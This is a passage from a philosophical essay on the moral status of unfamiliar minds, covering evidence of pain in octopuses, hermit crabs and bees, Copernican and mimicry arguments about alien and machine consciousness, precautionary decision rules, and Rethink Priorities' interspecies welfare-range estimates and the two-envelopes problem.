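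Lee reports that David Papineau goes further, arguing that a surprisingly wide range of physical properties fit our use of "conscious" equally well. Pautz thinks such indeterminacy can lead to absurd results. Suppose a brain in a vat matches the brain of someone smelling perfume. On some materialist theories it has the same experience as that person, and on others it has no smell experience at all. If it were indeterminate which theory is true, it would be indeterminate whether the brain in the vat smells anything.

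Suppose, though, that it is indeterminate whether the silicon alien is conscious. There might be ten equally good ways to make the word precise, and the alien might count as conscious on seven of them. If only conscious beings are moral patients, it is then indeterminate whether the alien is one. This is different from thinking there is a 70 per cent chance that the alien is conscious, in which case we might give its interests seven-tenths of the usual weight. Better instruments might raise that chance to 99 per cent or lower it to 1, but in the indeterminate case the explorers could know every relevant fact and still not know what to do. The alien's pain would not be seven-tenths as strong either, since it might be excruciating on each of the seven definitions.

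Lee separates indeterminate questions from *empty* ones. He calls a question empty if its answer, even a definite one, wouldn't tell us where an important boundary lies. He supposes that lobsters are only just conscious and imagines people whose slightly narrower concept of consciousness leaves lobsters out. They agree with us that if lobsters feel conscious pain, it is wrong to boil them alive. But what they mean by "conscious" doesn't apply to lobsters, so they keep boiling them. On the common-sense view, these people are missing something important, but one kind of deflationary pluralist thinks their concept is as good as ours.

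Boiling lobsters can't be wrong when we do it and harmless when others do it, since the same thing happens to the lobster. If the pluralist is right, whether it is wrong must depend on what goes on inside the lobster, not on which side of a nearly arbitrary line we put it.

Moral weight might then change gradually as those inner facts change. Pautz's comparison of two almost equal pains relies on a principle that supports this: states that differ only slightly in nature can't differ enormously in the reasons they give us. If a thousand creatures ranged from one that is definitely not conscious, with a weight of 0, to a human, with a weight of 1, and each differed only slightly from the next, no single step could raise the weight from 0 to 1. There may be no exact point at which moral standing begins, but creatures near the boundary would have so little weight that a small mistake about where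 to draw it would hardly matter.

Pautz could accept the principle and still reject this picture. If consciousness is a basic relation, a small change in the brain might create it, and two neighbours in the row would then differ enormously. The principle supports the case for Lee's aliens less strongly than the case for lobsters, because the aliens' states play the same role as ours but may be very different physically.

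The principle also does not imply that weight keeps rising all the way to the human. It rules out sudden jumps, but weight could rise from 0 to 1 between the 300th and 400th creatures and stay level after that. An octopus in 600th place would then count as much as a human, despite the 399 creatures between them.

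## Evidence and uncertainty about unfamiliar minds

Nobody can directly observe whatever makes someone else's mind count morally. When I burn my hand, it hurts, and I wince, swear and run for the tap. You have the same kind of body and brain and react the same way, so burning your hand presumably hurts you too. This is the argument from analogy, and it gets weaker the less the other being resembles me.

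Humans resemble one another closely enough that researchers can communicate with some people who can't move or speak. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Birch described how Adrian Owen's group put patients whom doctors presumed vegetative into a brain scanner and asked them questions. The group told them to imagine playing tennis for "yes" and finding their way around their house for "no". The two tasks produce very different brain activity in healthy people, and some of the patients produced the same patterns. The researchers could interpret these patterns because healthy people had told them what they were imagining when each one appeared. Octopuses can't give reports like these to help researchers interpret the brain activity of other octopuses.

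An octopus's ancestors separated from ours at least 500 million years ago, and its arms do much of their sensing and moving without the brain. The silicon alien resembles us only in what it does. Each missing resemblance removes a reason to think that a being feels, but isn't a reason to think that it feels nothing. Behaviour can also mislead us about animals we know well. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2026) points out that a horse may run in much the same way when it is frightened as when a drug has stimulated it.

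*A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* reports that early reviewers of invertebrate pain relied on analogy. It adds that calling a stimulus painful and then inferring pain from the animal's response is circular. Nearly all animals have nociceptors, which detect damage and can trigger a withdrawal without any feeling. Experimenters therefore look for behaviour that a reflex can't explain.

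### Octopuses, hermit crabs and bumblebees

In *Behavioral and neurophysiological evidence suggests affective pain experience in octopus* (2021), Crook let each octopus explore a tank for 15 minutes and noted whether it preferred the end chamber with spotted walls or the one with striped walls. The next day she sedated it, injected dilute acetic acid or salt water under the skin of one arm, let it recover and shut it in its preferred chamber for 20 minutes. A few hours later, the eight octopuses given acid avoided that chamber, while the seven given salt water kept their old preferences. Because the injection had happened elsewhere and under sedation, the octopuses given acid had apparently learned to link the chamber with a lasting bad state rather than with the injection itself. They also groomed the injected spot with their beaks for the full 20 minutes and stripped off a little skin.

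In a second experiment, researchers again injected octopuses with acid before putting them in their favourite chamber, then gave them lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, before putting them in the other chamber. These octopuses came to prefer the other chamber, but octopuses given lidocaine without acid did not. Jeffrey Mogil, a pain researcher who was not involved in the work, said "there's just no way to argue with any of this" (D'Angelo, 2021, *Octopuses Have Affective Pain Experience*).

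Alexandra Schnell and her colleagues, whose criticism Sinmez and colleagues report, have since argued that the octopuses' preference for the second chamber might have nothing to do with relief. Crook had no group that received acid and then salt water in place of lidocaine. Her first experiment showed that acid alone drives an octopus out of its favourite chamber, and an octopus that avoids one end of the tank will spend more time at the other. Crook also recorded nerve signals that lasted more than half an hour after the acid and stopped soon after lidocaine. But she made these recordings after removing the central brain, so they show that the arm sends a lasting signal, not what happens when that signal reaches the brain. Neither criticism affects the finding that octopuses avoid a chamber after receiving acid there.

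Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and hardly ever leave one unless another is available. Elwood (2025), in *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, reviews experiments, many of them his own, in which crabs received electric shocks inside their shells. In one, the voltage rose with each shock. Crabs in a preferred species of shell left at an average of 17.7 volts, compared with 14.99 volts for crabs in a less preferred species. In another, 95 per cent of crabs in plain water eventually left their shells, compared with 80 per cent of those that could smell a harmless animal and 41 per cent of those that could smell a predator. A simple reflex would not depend on how good the shell was or what animals might be nearby.

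Most hermit crabs given weaker shocks stayed in their shells. But *Pain experience in hermit crabs?* (Elwood and Appel, 2009) reports that when offered a new shell, shocked crabs were more likely than unshocked crabs to move in and inspected it less carefully first. Similar changes appeared a day later in a related experiment. Elwood considers these results consistent with pain but says they don't prove it.

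The crabs could feel the shock while they were deciding. In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) tested whether bees could make a similar trade-off from memory. They gave 41 bees from eight colonies a choice of four feeders each. Two feeders always held 40 per cent sugar solution, and the other two held 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the group. Each pair had a different colour. The experimenters then heated the pair that always held 40 per cent to 55 °C.

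When all four feeders were equally sweet, heating one pair cut its share of feeding visits from half to about 30 per cent. When the cool feeders held weaker solution, the bees fed at the heated pair more often. On their last trip, the bees landed without feeding less than half as often as on their first, which suggests that they were choosing by colour instead of testing each feeder. In a follow-up with only ten bees, the bees landed in the same pattern even though the feeders were empty.

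The crucial comparison is less decisive than this summary suggests. Bees visit a 40 per cent feeder less as the alternatives get sweeter, even when no feeder is heated. The evidence for a trade-off is that this decline was steeper with heat. If heat had no such effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about four times in a hundred. Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, warn against putting too much weight on any single finding in this field, because other researchers have not directly or extensively repeated some of the findings.

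### How much a trade-off can show

If the results hold up, their value as evidence depends on how often an animal without feelings would behave the same way. Suppose we start 20 per cent confident that bees are sentient, and think a sentient bee would pass the test four times in five. If a bee without feelings would pass only one time in twenty, a pass should raise our confidence to 80 per cent. If it would pass half the time, our confidence should rise only to about 29 per cent.

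Research on the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny worm with 302 neurons, suggests that the second assumption may be nearer the truth. If experimenters put a harmful barrier between the worm and a smell that signals food, it is more likely to cross when the smell is stronger, the barrier is weaker or the worm has gone longer without food. Brembs says that the worm's apparent weighing of hunger against the risk of drying out results from a single inhibitory synapse, a connection through which one nerve cell makes another less active. He thinks that as neurobiologists trace more circuits, they will find similarly simple causes for other behaviour that looks like a decision.

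Brown and Birch answer that it would be wrong to drop a test just because *C. elegans* passes it. They think the details of each trade-off and the mechanism behind it both matter. Some wasps that lay their eggs in caterpillars seem to decide when to leave a patch of hosts by a fixed rule based on how many they have met. This rule balances costs and benefits well without the wasp representing either. Rats seem to do something quite different. When Michel Cabanac and a colleague gave thirsty rats sweetened liquid at the end of a cold tunnel, the rats drank a little more with each small rise in temperature or sweetness. The experimenters could use these results to predict how much a rat would drink at a combination it had never encountered. Cabanac proposed that the rat converts cold and sweetness into a common currency of feeling, and drinks for as long as the experience is good on balance.

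Brown had earlier doubted that pain works like this. Pain grabs attention, and someone with a bad toothache may be worse at weighing up anything else. It is also unclear whether anyone has tested if people can make such trade-offs without being conscious of what they are trading. If they can, the bees' behaviour would be weaker evidence of feeling. Until someone finds out, the experiments are strong evidence against the old idea that crabs and insects are reflex machines, but only moderate evidence that they feel pain.

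Researchers look for several kinds of evidence in the same animal. SelfAwarePatterns' *The edge of sentience in animals* (2024) lists the eight criteria for pain in Birch's book on sentience. They include brain regions that combine information from different senses, flexible protection of a wound, and giving up other rewards for a painkiller when injured. Moods also provide evidence. Experimenters can teach an animal that one cue brings food and another doesn't, then show it a cue in between. Animals in a bad state tend to respond as if they expect no food, and *Stress produces negative judgement bias in cuttlefish* extends this test to cephalopods. In other experiments, crayfish given electric shocks hid in the dark more than usual, and drugs that relieve anxiety in humans reduced this behavior.

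### The Copernican argument

The explorers could try some of these tests on the silicon alien, but they would have trouble interpreting the results because they don't know what would injure it, which substances would dull any pain it feels or what it would count as a reward. Schwitzgebel and Pober try to avoid relying on such knowledge or on any particular theory of consciousness.

The observable universe contains roughly a trillion galaxies. If behaviourally sophisticated life arises only once in every billion of them, there will be about a thousand such species over the lifetime of the universe. If humans were the only conscious one, we would be astonishingly lucky, as if Earth happened to lie at the exact centre of the universe. Astronomers assume that Earth has no such privileged position unless they find evidence that it does. By the same reasoning, we should assume that the other species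 are conscious until we have evidence that they are not.

One can object that every species is unusual in some way. Any five cards from a shuffled deck are an improbable hand, and most hands need no explanation. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that being the only conscious species would be more like drawing a royal flush, because consciousness is at least a serious candidate for what gives life value. Someone who prefers a broader category, such as quasi-consciousness, can restate the argument in those terms.

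A harder objection comes from the anthropic principle, according to which observers can find themselves only where observers can exist. We aren't surprised to live on a habitable planet, however rare such planets are, and perhaps we shouldn't be surprised to be conscious either, since only conscious beings could wonder about it. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that the comparison must be limited to places that can host intelligent observers, and then say that we are not special among those. But this helps only if an intelligent alien without consciousness would count as an observer. If observing requires consciousness, any being that asks the question will be conscious, even if conscious beings are a tiny minority of intelligent ones. The argument must then rest on the claim that it would be arbitrary for such similar behaviour to come with experience here and without it elsewhere. That claim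 has some force, though less than the comparison with the centre of the universe suggests.

### Whether consciousness needs our kind of biology

Pober and Schwitzgebel extended this reasoning in 2026 to what minds can be made of. They argue for substrate flexibility, the claim that consciousness can arise in different kinds of physical material:

1. The universe contains at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species over its lifetime.
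2. These species are made of substantially different materials.
3. Some of the species made of different materials are conscious.
4. Therefore, consciousness can arise in substantially different materials.

The second premise is about chemistry. Life on Earth builds its proteins from a set of twenty amino acids that covers the useful range of sizes and reactions to water very well. But chemists have searched only some of the possible sets and found thousands of others that do comparably well. Frances Arnold and her colleagues have also got bacteria to make bonds between silicon and carbon, which no known organism does naturally. Large animals need cells that send each other fast signals, and Pober and Schwitzgebel see no reason why only our chemistry could produce such cells.

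For the third premise, they suppose that at least 20 per cent of the thousand species, or 200, are conscious, since we would be strikingly lucky to be conscious if the figure were 2 per cent. All 200 could share our chemistry, and every species with a different chemistry could feel nothing, but then conscious and unconscious species would not differ in what they can do, and our material would be special for no known reason.

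The explorers need a stronger conclusion than this, because some species with unfamiliar chemistry could be conscious without this alien being one of them. If all the explorers knew was that a fifth of sophisticated species are conscious, they should think there is only a one-in-five chance that this alien is. To presume that it is conscious, they need the earlier version of the argument, which covers sophisticated aliens in general.

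The main opposition comes from philosophers and scientists who think the details of our biology matter. Their usual target is a thought experiment by Tom Cuda and David Chalmers, in which surgeons replace a person's neurons with silicon chips, one by one. If each chip does exactly what its neuron did, the person will still say that nothing has changed, so presumably she is still conscious. Pober and Schwitzgebel report a reply from Rosa Cao, Ned Block and Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argue that a neuron does far more than pass on a signal. It also responds to chemicals in the blood and to gases that drift through its membrane, and slow internal changes affect what it does later, so anything that copied all of this would probably have to be another neuron.

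Pober and Schwitzgebel agree with these critics about the chips, and allow that *humanlike* consciousness may need something very like a human brain. But the alien's experiences, if it has any, may be nothing like ours, and we can't infer what they would need from the failure of the chip argument. Molluscs' nervous systems already differ from ours, since many of their nerve cells have branches that both send and receive signals, while ours mostly have separate branches for each.

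Block also argues that resemblance to humans at the right level of detail is the only sufficient ground we have for calling another being conscious. If he is right, the explorers have no sufficient ground for calling the alien conscious. Pober and Schwitzgebel offer the Copernican principle as a second ground, so anyone who doubts that principle will find Block's argument hard to answer. Anil Seth holds that consciousness depends on intrinsic properties of its biological basis. If what matters is being alive, with a body to maintain, an alien organism with strange chemistry may still qualify, but a computer won't.

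Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about computers. Pober thinks we should assume that a material can't support consciousness until we have reason to think it can, and that their joint argument gives us no such reason for present-day chips. Schwitzgebel thinks it is arbitrary to exclude those chips once we have accepted that other materials can support consciousness.

### Mimics

Even if chips could support consciousness, it would be hard to tell from a machine's behaviour whether it was conscious. Suppose an alien climbs out of a spaceship and a robot rolls out of a factory, and both greet you in the same words. Schwitzgebel and Pober think you should presume that the alien is conscious but not the robot. The robot's makers designed it to behave like a conscious being to get a certain reaction from people, and that fully explains the greeting. Nobody designed the alien to impress us, so its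 behaviour needs another explanation, and consciousness is a good one.

The mimicry argument doesn't prove that the robot is unconscious. Some things may be impossible to imitate well without being conscious, and Schwitzgebel and Pober recommend scepticism or uncertainty, not denial. They also apply the argument only to features that people copied. If the robot began to guard a damaged wheel, and nothing in its design or training explained this, the argument would give us no reason to ignore the behaviour.

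Hermit crabs have never learned how humans express pain, so this worry doesn't affect the experiments above, but it could affect the silicon alien. Suppose another species built the alien's ancestors as companions and gave them grammar and teamwork to make them pleasant to live with. The explorers would see the same behaviour but should be much less confident that the alien is conscious. They need to know something about the alien's history to use either argument properly.

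### Opinion in the mid-2020s

Brown and Birch report that hardly anyone now disputes that other mammals are sentient, and that the controversy has moved to fish, crustaceans, insects and octopuses. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 89 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that cats are conscious, compared with 65 per cent for fish and 35 per cent for flies. The figure was 3 per cent for the AI systems of the time and 39 per cent for future ones. Sinmez and colleagues note that by 2026 there was still no agreed test that works across species.

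*Animal welfare risks from commercial practices involving cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* reports that the UK recognised both groups as sentient in 2022 after a review of more than 300 studies, although scientists continued to disagree about how to interpret those studies.

Public opinion on machines was close to that of specialists. In 2024 Noemi Dreksler and her colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience already existed. The median answer was 1 per cent among researchers and 5 per cent among the public. The median estimates for 2034 were 25 and 30 per cent.

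### Two rules for acting under doubt

People have to decide how to treat octopuses and where to drill while still uncertain which beings are sentient. Jeff Sebo, in *The Moral Problem of Other Minds* (2018), proposes multiplying the probability that a being is sentient by how much it would matter if it were. Birch, in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), instead asks whether there is enough evidence to make a being a *sentience candidate*. The evidence must show a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and it must be rich enough to tell us what might harm the being and how to prevent it. In his view, we owe candidates precautions in proportion to the risk, and panels of ordinary citizens, advised by experts, should judge what is proportionate.

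Suppose 1,000 small creatures burrow in the rock where the explorers want to drill. If the creatures are sentient, drilling will reduce the welfare of each by 2 units. That figure is a guess, since nobody has a settled way of estimating a strange creature's welfare range. Moving the drill would reduce the crew's total welfare by 150 units. On Sebo's rule, a 10 per cent chance of sentience gives an expected loss of 0.1 × 2 × 1,000, or 200 units, so the explorers should move the drill. At 5 per cent, the expected loss is 100 units, so they should drill at the original site.

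Under Birch's rule, the difference between a 5 and a 10 per cent chance of sentience may not matter, because the burrowers are probably sentience candidates either way if they nurse their wounds and give up food to avoid heat. The explorers would then look for a reasonable precaution, such as spending 5 units on vibrations that drive the creatures out before drilling starts. Sebo's rule also supports this precaution, even if the chance of sentience were only 1 per cent, because the expected loss would still be 20 units. The rules differ when the only precaution is expensive. Birch's panel would have to decide whether 150 units is too much to ask, and it is hard to see how it could do so without knowing roughly how likely the harm is and how many creatures it would affect.

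Now suppose the rock contains no burrowers, only a trillion microbes, and there is one chance in a billion that microbes are sentient. If drilling would do 2 units of harm to each sentient microbe, the expected harm is 2,000 units, and under Sebo's rule, the explorers should move. But either all the microbes are sentient or, almost certainly, none of them is, so the explorers would be giving up 150 units to avoid a harm that almost certainly won't happen. With enough microbes, no sacrifice would be too large under the rule, and the same problem arises for any huge population of very small minds.

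One solution is to ignore very small chances. Sebo and Robert Long, writing about AI systems, argue for considering any being with at least a one in a thousand chance of sentience, which allows us to ignore a chance of one in a billion. But a cut-off has strange effects when there are many beings. If each of the trillion microbes has a one in a thousand chance of sentience, their expected loss is 2 billion units, but if the chance is slightly lower, their loss is not counted at all.

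Birch's rule excludes the microbes more naturally. Nobody has evidence that they feel anything, or any idea what a precaution for them would be, so they are not candidates. The figure of one in a billion isn't based on evidence either, and a rule that lets such a figure outweigh everything else is hard to trust. But Birch's rule avoids the problem of vast numbers only when the evidence is poor. If insects are candidates, a panel has to consider that a farmer who sprays a field may be harming millions of them, and if it gives this little weight, it needs to explain why the numbers don't matter more.

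The silicon alien poses the opposite problem for Birch's rule. If the Copernican argument works, the alien is more likely to be conscious than a bee is. But we know that heat is bad for bees, and nobody knows whether anything feels bad to the alien. The alien may therefore fail the second half of Birch's test and get less protection than the bee. Birch classifies beings that are not yet candidates, but might become candidates with further study, as *investigation priorities*. On his approach, the explorers should study the alien before they drill.

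## Comparing welfare between very different minds

The explorers' decision about the burrowing creatures depended on a guess that drilling would reduce each one's welfare by 2 units. If the true figure were 0.02, a 10 per cent chance of sentience would give an expected loss of 2 units instead of 200, and driving the creatures out first would not be worth even the 5 units it required.

Without a common scale for welfare, the principle of equal consideration cannot guide a choice between a human's interests and an octopus's, even for someone who sincerely accepts it.

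People who work with animals also have to compare welfare between very different minds. *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons* discusses whether docking a pig's tail is worse than trimming a chicken's beak. The philosopher Heather Browning imagines a zoo manager who can buy either hiding places for ten lungfish or a heated rock for a lion.

Animal welfare scientists mostly grade animals' welfare by rank. *Beyond ordinal scales* (2025), by the philosopher Bob Fischer, gives the example of the Five Domains Model, which grades welfare problems from A (none) to E (very severe) without specifying how much worse an E is than a D. Ranks are enough for a farmer deciding when to step in, but they don't help a government choose between helping a thousand animals a little and ten animals a lot. Asking the public doesn't solve this problem either. In one survey that Fischer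 cites, people would pay about the same to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory waterfowl.

### From a welfare range to a total

A being's welfare range is the distance between the best and the worst welfare it can have at a time. *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* limits this range to the normal variation among typical members of the species. This excludes merely imaginable changes, such as a god giving a pig a superhuman mind, because counting them would give every pig an enormous range. The range also isn't limited to what an animal's actual circumstances allow, because then a pig locked in a crate for life would have almost no range, and we could no longer explain why locking it up was a tragedy.

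The range then enters a simple calculation:

change in welfare = welfare range × share of the range gained or lost × duration × number of individuals

Rethink Priorities illustrates the idea with hens, assuming that human welfare runs from −50 to +50 and a chicken's from −5 to +5, a tenth of the human range. In this example, hens in conventional cages are halfway down the negative part of their range, at −2.5, and cage-free hens are a quarter of the way down, at −1.25. Moving 1,000 hens out of cages for a year therefore gains 1.25 × 1,000, or 1,250 units. A year of human life in full health is worth 50 units on this scale, so the reform does as much good as 25 healthy human years.

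The example assumes welfare ranges are symmetrical around zero. If a chicken's welfare ran from −9 to +1, the range would still be 10 units, but a quarter of the negative part would be 2.25 units, so the reform would do nearly twice as much good.

A welfare range also leaves out how long a creature lives. An animal with half the human range and a lifespan of 10 years has a sixteenth of the lifetime capacity of a human who lives for 80. So a range of one-third for chickens would mean that a chicken's feelings at a given moment can be about a third as intense as ours, not that three chickens are worth one person.

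### The Moral Weight Project

Rethink Priorities tried to quantify the first term in this formula. Its Moral Weight Project, which Fischer led, ran from May 2021 to February 2023 and produced estimates for eleven farmed species. The 2024 book *Weighing Animal Welfare* gave revised figures.

The project assumes unitarianism and also hedonism, the view that only good and bad feelings affect welfare. An animal's welfare range is then the gap between its most intense pleasure and its most intense pain. Nobody can measure that gap, so the team started from theories about what such feelings are for. These feelings might represent how good or bad something is, let an animal compare unlike options, or help it learn. If any of these theories is right, animals with more complex concepts, decisions and emotions might have a greater range of feeling. I find this step the weakest, because a complex mind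 might have more finely graded feelings without having stronger ones, just as a thermometer with more marks is more precise but doesn't measure higher temperatures.

The team next looked for traits that could serve as indirect signs of this complexity, such as parental care, a self-concept and reversal learning, which is the ability to drop a response that used to earn a reward. *The Welfare Range Table* records the scientific evidence on more than 90 of these traits. The reviewers seldom found evidence that an animal lacked a trait. Far more often, nobody had looked for the trait, especially in invertebrates and when the trait was emotional. The project counted these gaps against the animal.

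It then combined the results using several models. According to a passage from the book in a discussion of *Is RP’s Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?*, the team gave them these weights:

- **Simple additive model, 60 per cent.** The more proxies an animal has, the wider its range.
- **Neurophysiological model, 30 per cent.** The range depends on features of the nervous system, including the number of neurons.
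- **Equality model, 10 per cent.** Every sentient animal has the same range as a human.

In 2023 the team used a different mix of models and left out the equality model, because critics could accuse it of biasing the results in favour of animals. The project's technical note, *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, describes the simulations the team ran to allow for uncertainty about the models and the proxies. The team also adjusted the 2023 figures for the chance that some animals experience time faster than we do.

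Finally, the team scaled each range by the probability that the animal is sentient. In the table below, a human's range is 1 and all figures include this adjustment.

| Animal | 2023, 5th percentile | 2023, median | 2023, 95th percentile | Book, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 | 0.44 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 | 0.40 |
| Octopus | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 | 0.27 |
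| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 | 0.24 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 | 0.27 |
| Black soldier fly | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 | 0.073 |

The intervals are wide. If we put the 2023 chicken figures into the hen example, moving 1,000 hens out of cages is worth half a healthy human year at the 5th percentile, 83 years at the median and 217 years at the 95th percentile.

The book's figure for shrimp is nearly nine times the earlier one. Part of the rise may come from comparing a mean with a median, since a few very high values pull up a mean. But Fischer writes in *New Open Access Book* that the basic method has not changed, and an estimate that can change this much under the same basic method is too unstable to rely on heavily. Rethink Priorities called its 2023 numbers placeholders.

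The project reports more confidence in rougher claims. Assuming hedonism, and assuming the animals are sentient, it gave a 65 per cent chance that the welfare ranges of humans and the farmed vertebrates it studied are within a factor of ten of each other. It gave a 60 per cent chance that the invertebrates are within a factor of a hundred of those vertebrates. Fischer stands by the project's main result, which he sums up as the claim that many farmed animals can probably have pains not much less intense than ours.

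### What drives the estimates

*Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?* shows that multiplying the share of proxies an animal has by its probability of sentience comes close to the simulated 2023 medians. The result therefore depends heavily on which traits are on the list. Each trait is scored as either present or absent, so a hen that looks after her chicks gets the same credit for parental care as a human who raises a child for eighteen years. Rethink Priorities concedes that this is crude, but it sees no way to score degrees of parental care without introducing a bias towards humans.

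The method also produces some odd results. In 2023, for example, bees scored higher than salmon, at 0.071 to 0.056. Rethink Priorities finds this implausible too, but it kept the result because the two intervals overlap heavily and it knew of no principled way to correct the scores.

A comment on the same post complains that the weights of the three models are close to arbitrary and that the book seems to spend only one line on them. The equality model's 10 per cent weight guarantees any sentient animal an average range of at least 0.1, however simple it is and however badly it does on the other two models. Nematodes vastly outnumber humans, so if we extended this to them, they could easily dominate every calculation. *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* reports that Fischer doesn't think the method applies to silkworms or to anything as simple, and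 raises the possibility that the researchers set this limit because they disliked what the method would imply. Any method has limits, but stopping at silkworms needs a reason other than our dislike of the result.

Rethink Priorities also estimates that rejecting hedonism might cut the animal figures by about two-thirds, but not by much more. Suppose feelings make up only a third of a human's welfare range, and the rest comes from things a chicken can't have, such as knowledge and deep friendship. A chicken whose range is 0.33 of a human's under hedonism would then have a range of 0.11.

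The effect could be the opposite for stranger minds. On a hedonist scale, Chalmers's unfeeling Vulcan has a welfare range of zero, so nothing we do to her can make her worse off. Anyone who agrees with him that killing her would be terrible has to reject the scale.

### Neuron counts

Counting neurons would be much easier. The count is objective, doesn't require a list of 90 traits, and correlates at least roughly with intelligence. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 220 million, so a chicken's welfare range would be about 0.25% of a human's. Moving the 1,000 hens out of cages would then be worth about 0.6 healthy human years instead of 83.

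But most of what neurons do has no obvious connection with how intense an experience is. About four-fifths of human neurons are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. A brain might use millions of extra neurons for recognising faces or doing arithmetic without making a burn hurt any more. Neurons also differ in size, firing rate and number of connections, so two brains with equal counts may have little else in common. Most of an octopus's neurons are outside its central brain, so we would have to decide whether to count the ones in its arms.

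The link between brain size and intelligence doesn't help much in comparing how intensely animals suffer. Bees learn well with tiny brains, which suggests that the link is weak. Even if it were strong, we would still need a reason to think that more intelligent animals suffer more intensely, since we don't think that a toothache hurts more intelligent people more.

Brain size may still limit what a brain can do, which is a reason to doubt that nematodes, with a few hundred neurons, have wide welfare ranges. It doesn't follow that pain doubles whenever the number of neurons does. Rethink Priorities gives neuron counts some weight, which it describes as "a kind of compromise with community credences", and points out that some ways of using them would raise its figures for invertebrates. A silicon alien presumably has no neurons, but it would be absurd to conclude from this alone that it can't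 suffer.

### The two-envelopes problem

Suppose that, after weighing the evidence as well as we can, we think a chicken's range is equally likely to be the same as a human's or a hundredth of it. One human and ten chickens are each about to lose the same share of their range for the same length of time, and we can help either the human or the chickens, but not both.

If we measure in human ranges, a chicken is worth either 1 or 0.01, so its expected value is:

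0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505

Ten chickens are then worth 5.05 humans, and we should help the chickens. But if we measure in chicken ranges, a human is worth either 1 or 100:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 50.5

With only the unit changed, one human is now worth 50.5 chickens, which makes a chicken worth about 0.02 of a human, so we should help the human.

The two envelopes problem is named after an old puzzle. You are handed one of two envelopes and told that one contains twice as much money as the other. Whatever is in yours, the other seems equally likely to hold double or half as much. On average that is 1.25 times what you have, so you should swap. After swapping, you could reason the same way and swap back.

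The two chicken calculations disagree because one holds the human's range fixed and the other holds the chicken's fixed. If a human's range is 100 units under both hypotheses, a chicken's is 100 or 1, with an average of 50.5, and the ratio of the averages is 0.505. If a chicken's range is 100 under both, a human's is 100 or 10,000, with an average of 5,050, and the ratio is about 0.02. We can't work out which of these situations we are in just from how likely each hypothesis about the ratio is.

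The most natural solution is to hold the human range fixed and measure other ranges relative to it, as Rethink Priorities does. We know from experience what a human toothache is like, and discoveries about chicken brains won't make it better or worse, so we are unsure of the chicken's range, not ours. The chicken's range is also a bad unit because chickens might feel nothing. Their range would then be zero, and expressing a human's range in chicken units would mean dividing by zero.

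But a being on the other side could use the same reasoning. Suppose the silicon alien's range is equally likely to be the same as ours or a hundredth of it, and that one human and ten aliens are injured. A human medic holds the human range fixed, values each alien at 0.505 humans and treats the aliens. An alien medic holds the alien range fixed, values the human at 50.5 aliens and treats the human. They reach opposite decisions even though they agree on every ratio and probability. This is awkward if welfare is supposed to give everyone the same reasons. The medics arguably have different evidence, since each knows only its own kind of pain from the inside. That would explain why they disagree, but it wouldn't help anyone who has to write rules for both.

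Fixing the human welfare range also doesn't work when we are uncertain about ethics rather than about chickens. If one hypothesis is hedonism and the other holds that knowledge matters too, the human range differs between them, so neither the human range nor the chicken range is constant.

We could use the geometric mean, which doesn't depend on the unit. In human units, the geometric mean of 1 and 0.01 is √(1 × 0.01), or 0.1. In chicken units, the geometric mean of 1 and 100 is 10, so ten chickens again count as much as one human. But the geometric mean isn't the amount of welfare we should expect to produce, and it falls to zero if we add even a small chance that chickens feel nothing.

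Another proposal is to give each hypothesis votes in proportion to its probability. The first hypothesis favours the ten chickens and the second favours the human, so the vote is tied. Voting avoids the need for a unit, but only by ignoring how much is at stake under each hypothesis.

None of these options is fully satisfactory. I think holding the human range fixed is the best choice when we are uncertain about the other animal, as in most disputes about chickens and shrimp. It is harder to defend when we are uncertain about which theory of welfare is correct.

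### Whether the same things are good for every mind

To use a welfare range, we must also assume that a chicken's welfare and ours are amounts of the same thing. Setiya and Lin disagree about this. Setiya thinks the basic ingredients of welfare vary between subjects, a view philosophers call variabilism. They call its denial invariabilism.

Variabilism sounds like common sense. *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* quotes Richard Kraut, who says that flying unimpeded is good for birds. Being unable to fly seems bad for a bird in a small cage but not for a fish.

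According to a reply in the same work, flying is good for birds because of what it lets them do. They fly to find food, reach their nests and escape from predators, and fish swim for much the same reasons. If we keep asking what the movement is for, we arrive at things like pleasure, relief from pain and satisfied desires, which could be good for anyone capable of them. Invariabilists can still say that some creatures can't attain some goods. Fish can't engage in theoretical contemplation, for example, but it may be good for any being that can.

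This reply works well for birds and fish because both plausibly have pleasures and desires. With a mind that has neither, such as Chalmers's pure thinker, we might never find anything it shares with a fish. An invariabilist would have to say that the thinker's insights would be just as good for a fish if a fish could have them, which may be true, but I don't know how anyone would check.

Even if variabilism is true, we may still be able to compare welfare between different minds. A pianist may know that losing a finger would be worse for her than losing a friend, though music and friendship are very different goods. But she can compare them because she has had both, and nobody has lived as both a human and an octopus and can say which one's loss was greater.

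Variabilists could instead measure each being against the best life available to its own kind. A shrimp that lost half the welfare possible for a shrimp would then lose as much as a human who lost half the welfare possible for a human. This is the equality model, which gives every creature the same welfare range. Someone who adopted variabilism to protect the special importance of human goods might not want a scale on which two shrimp count for more than one human.

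### Minds that share nothing with ours

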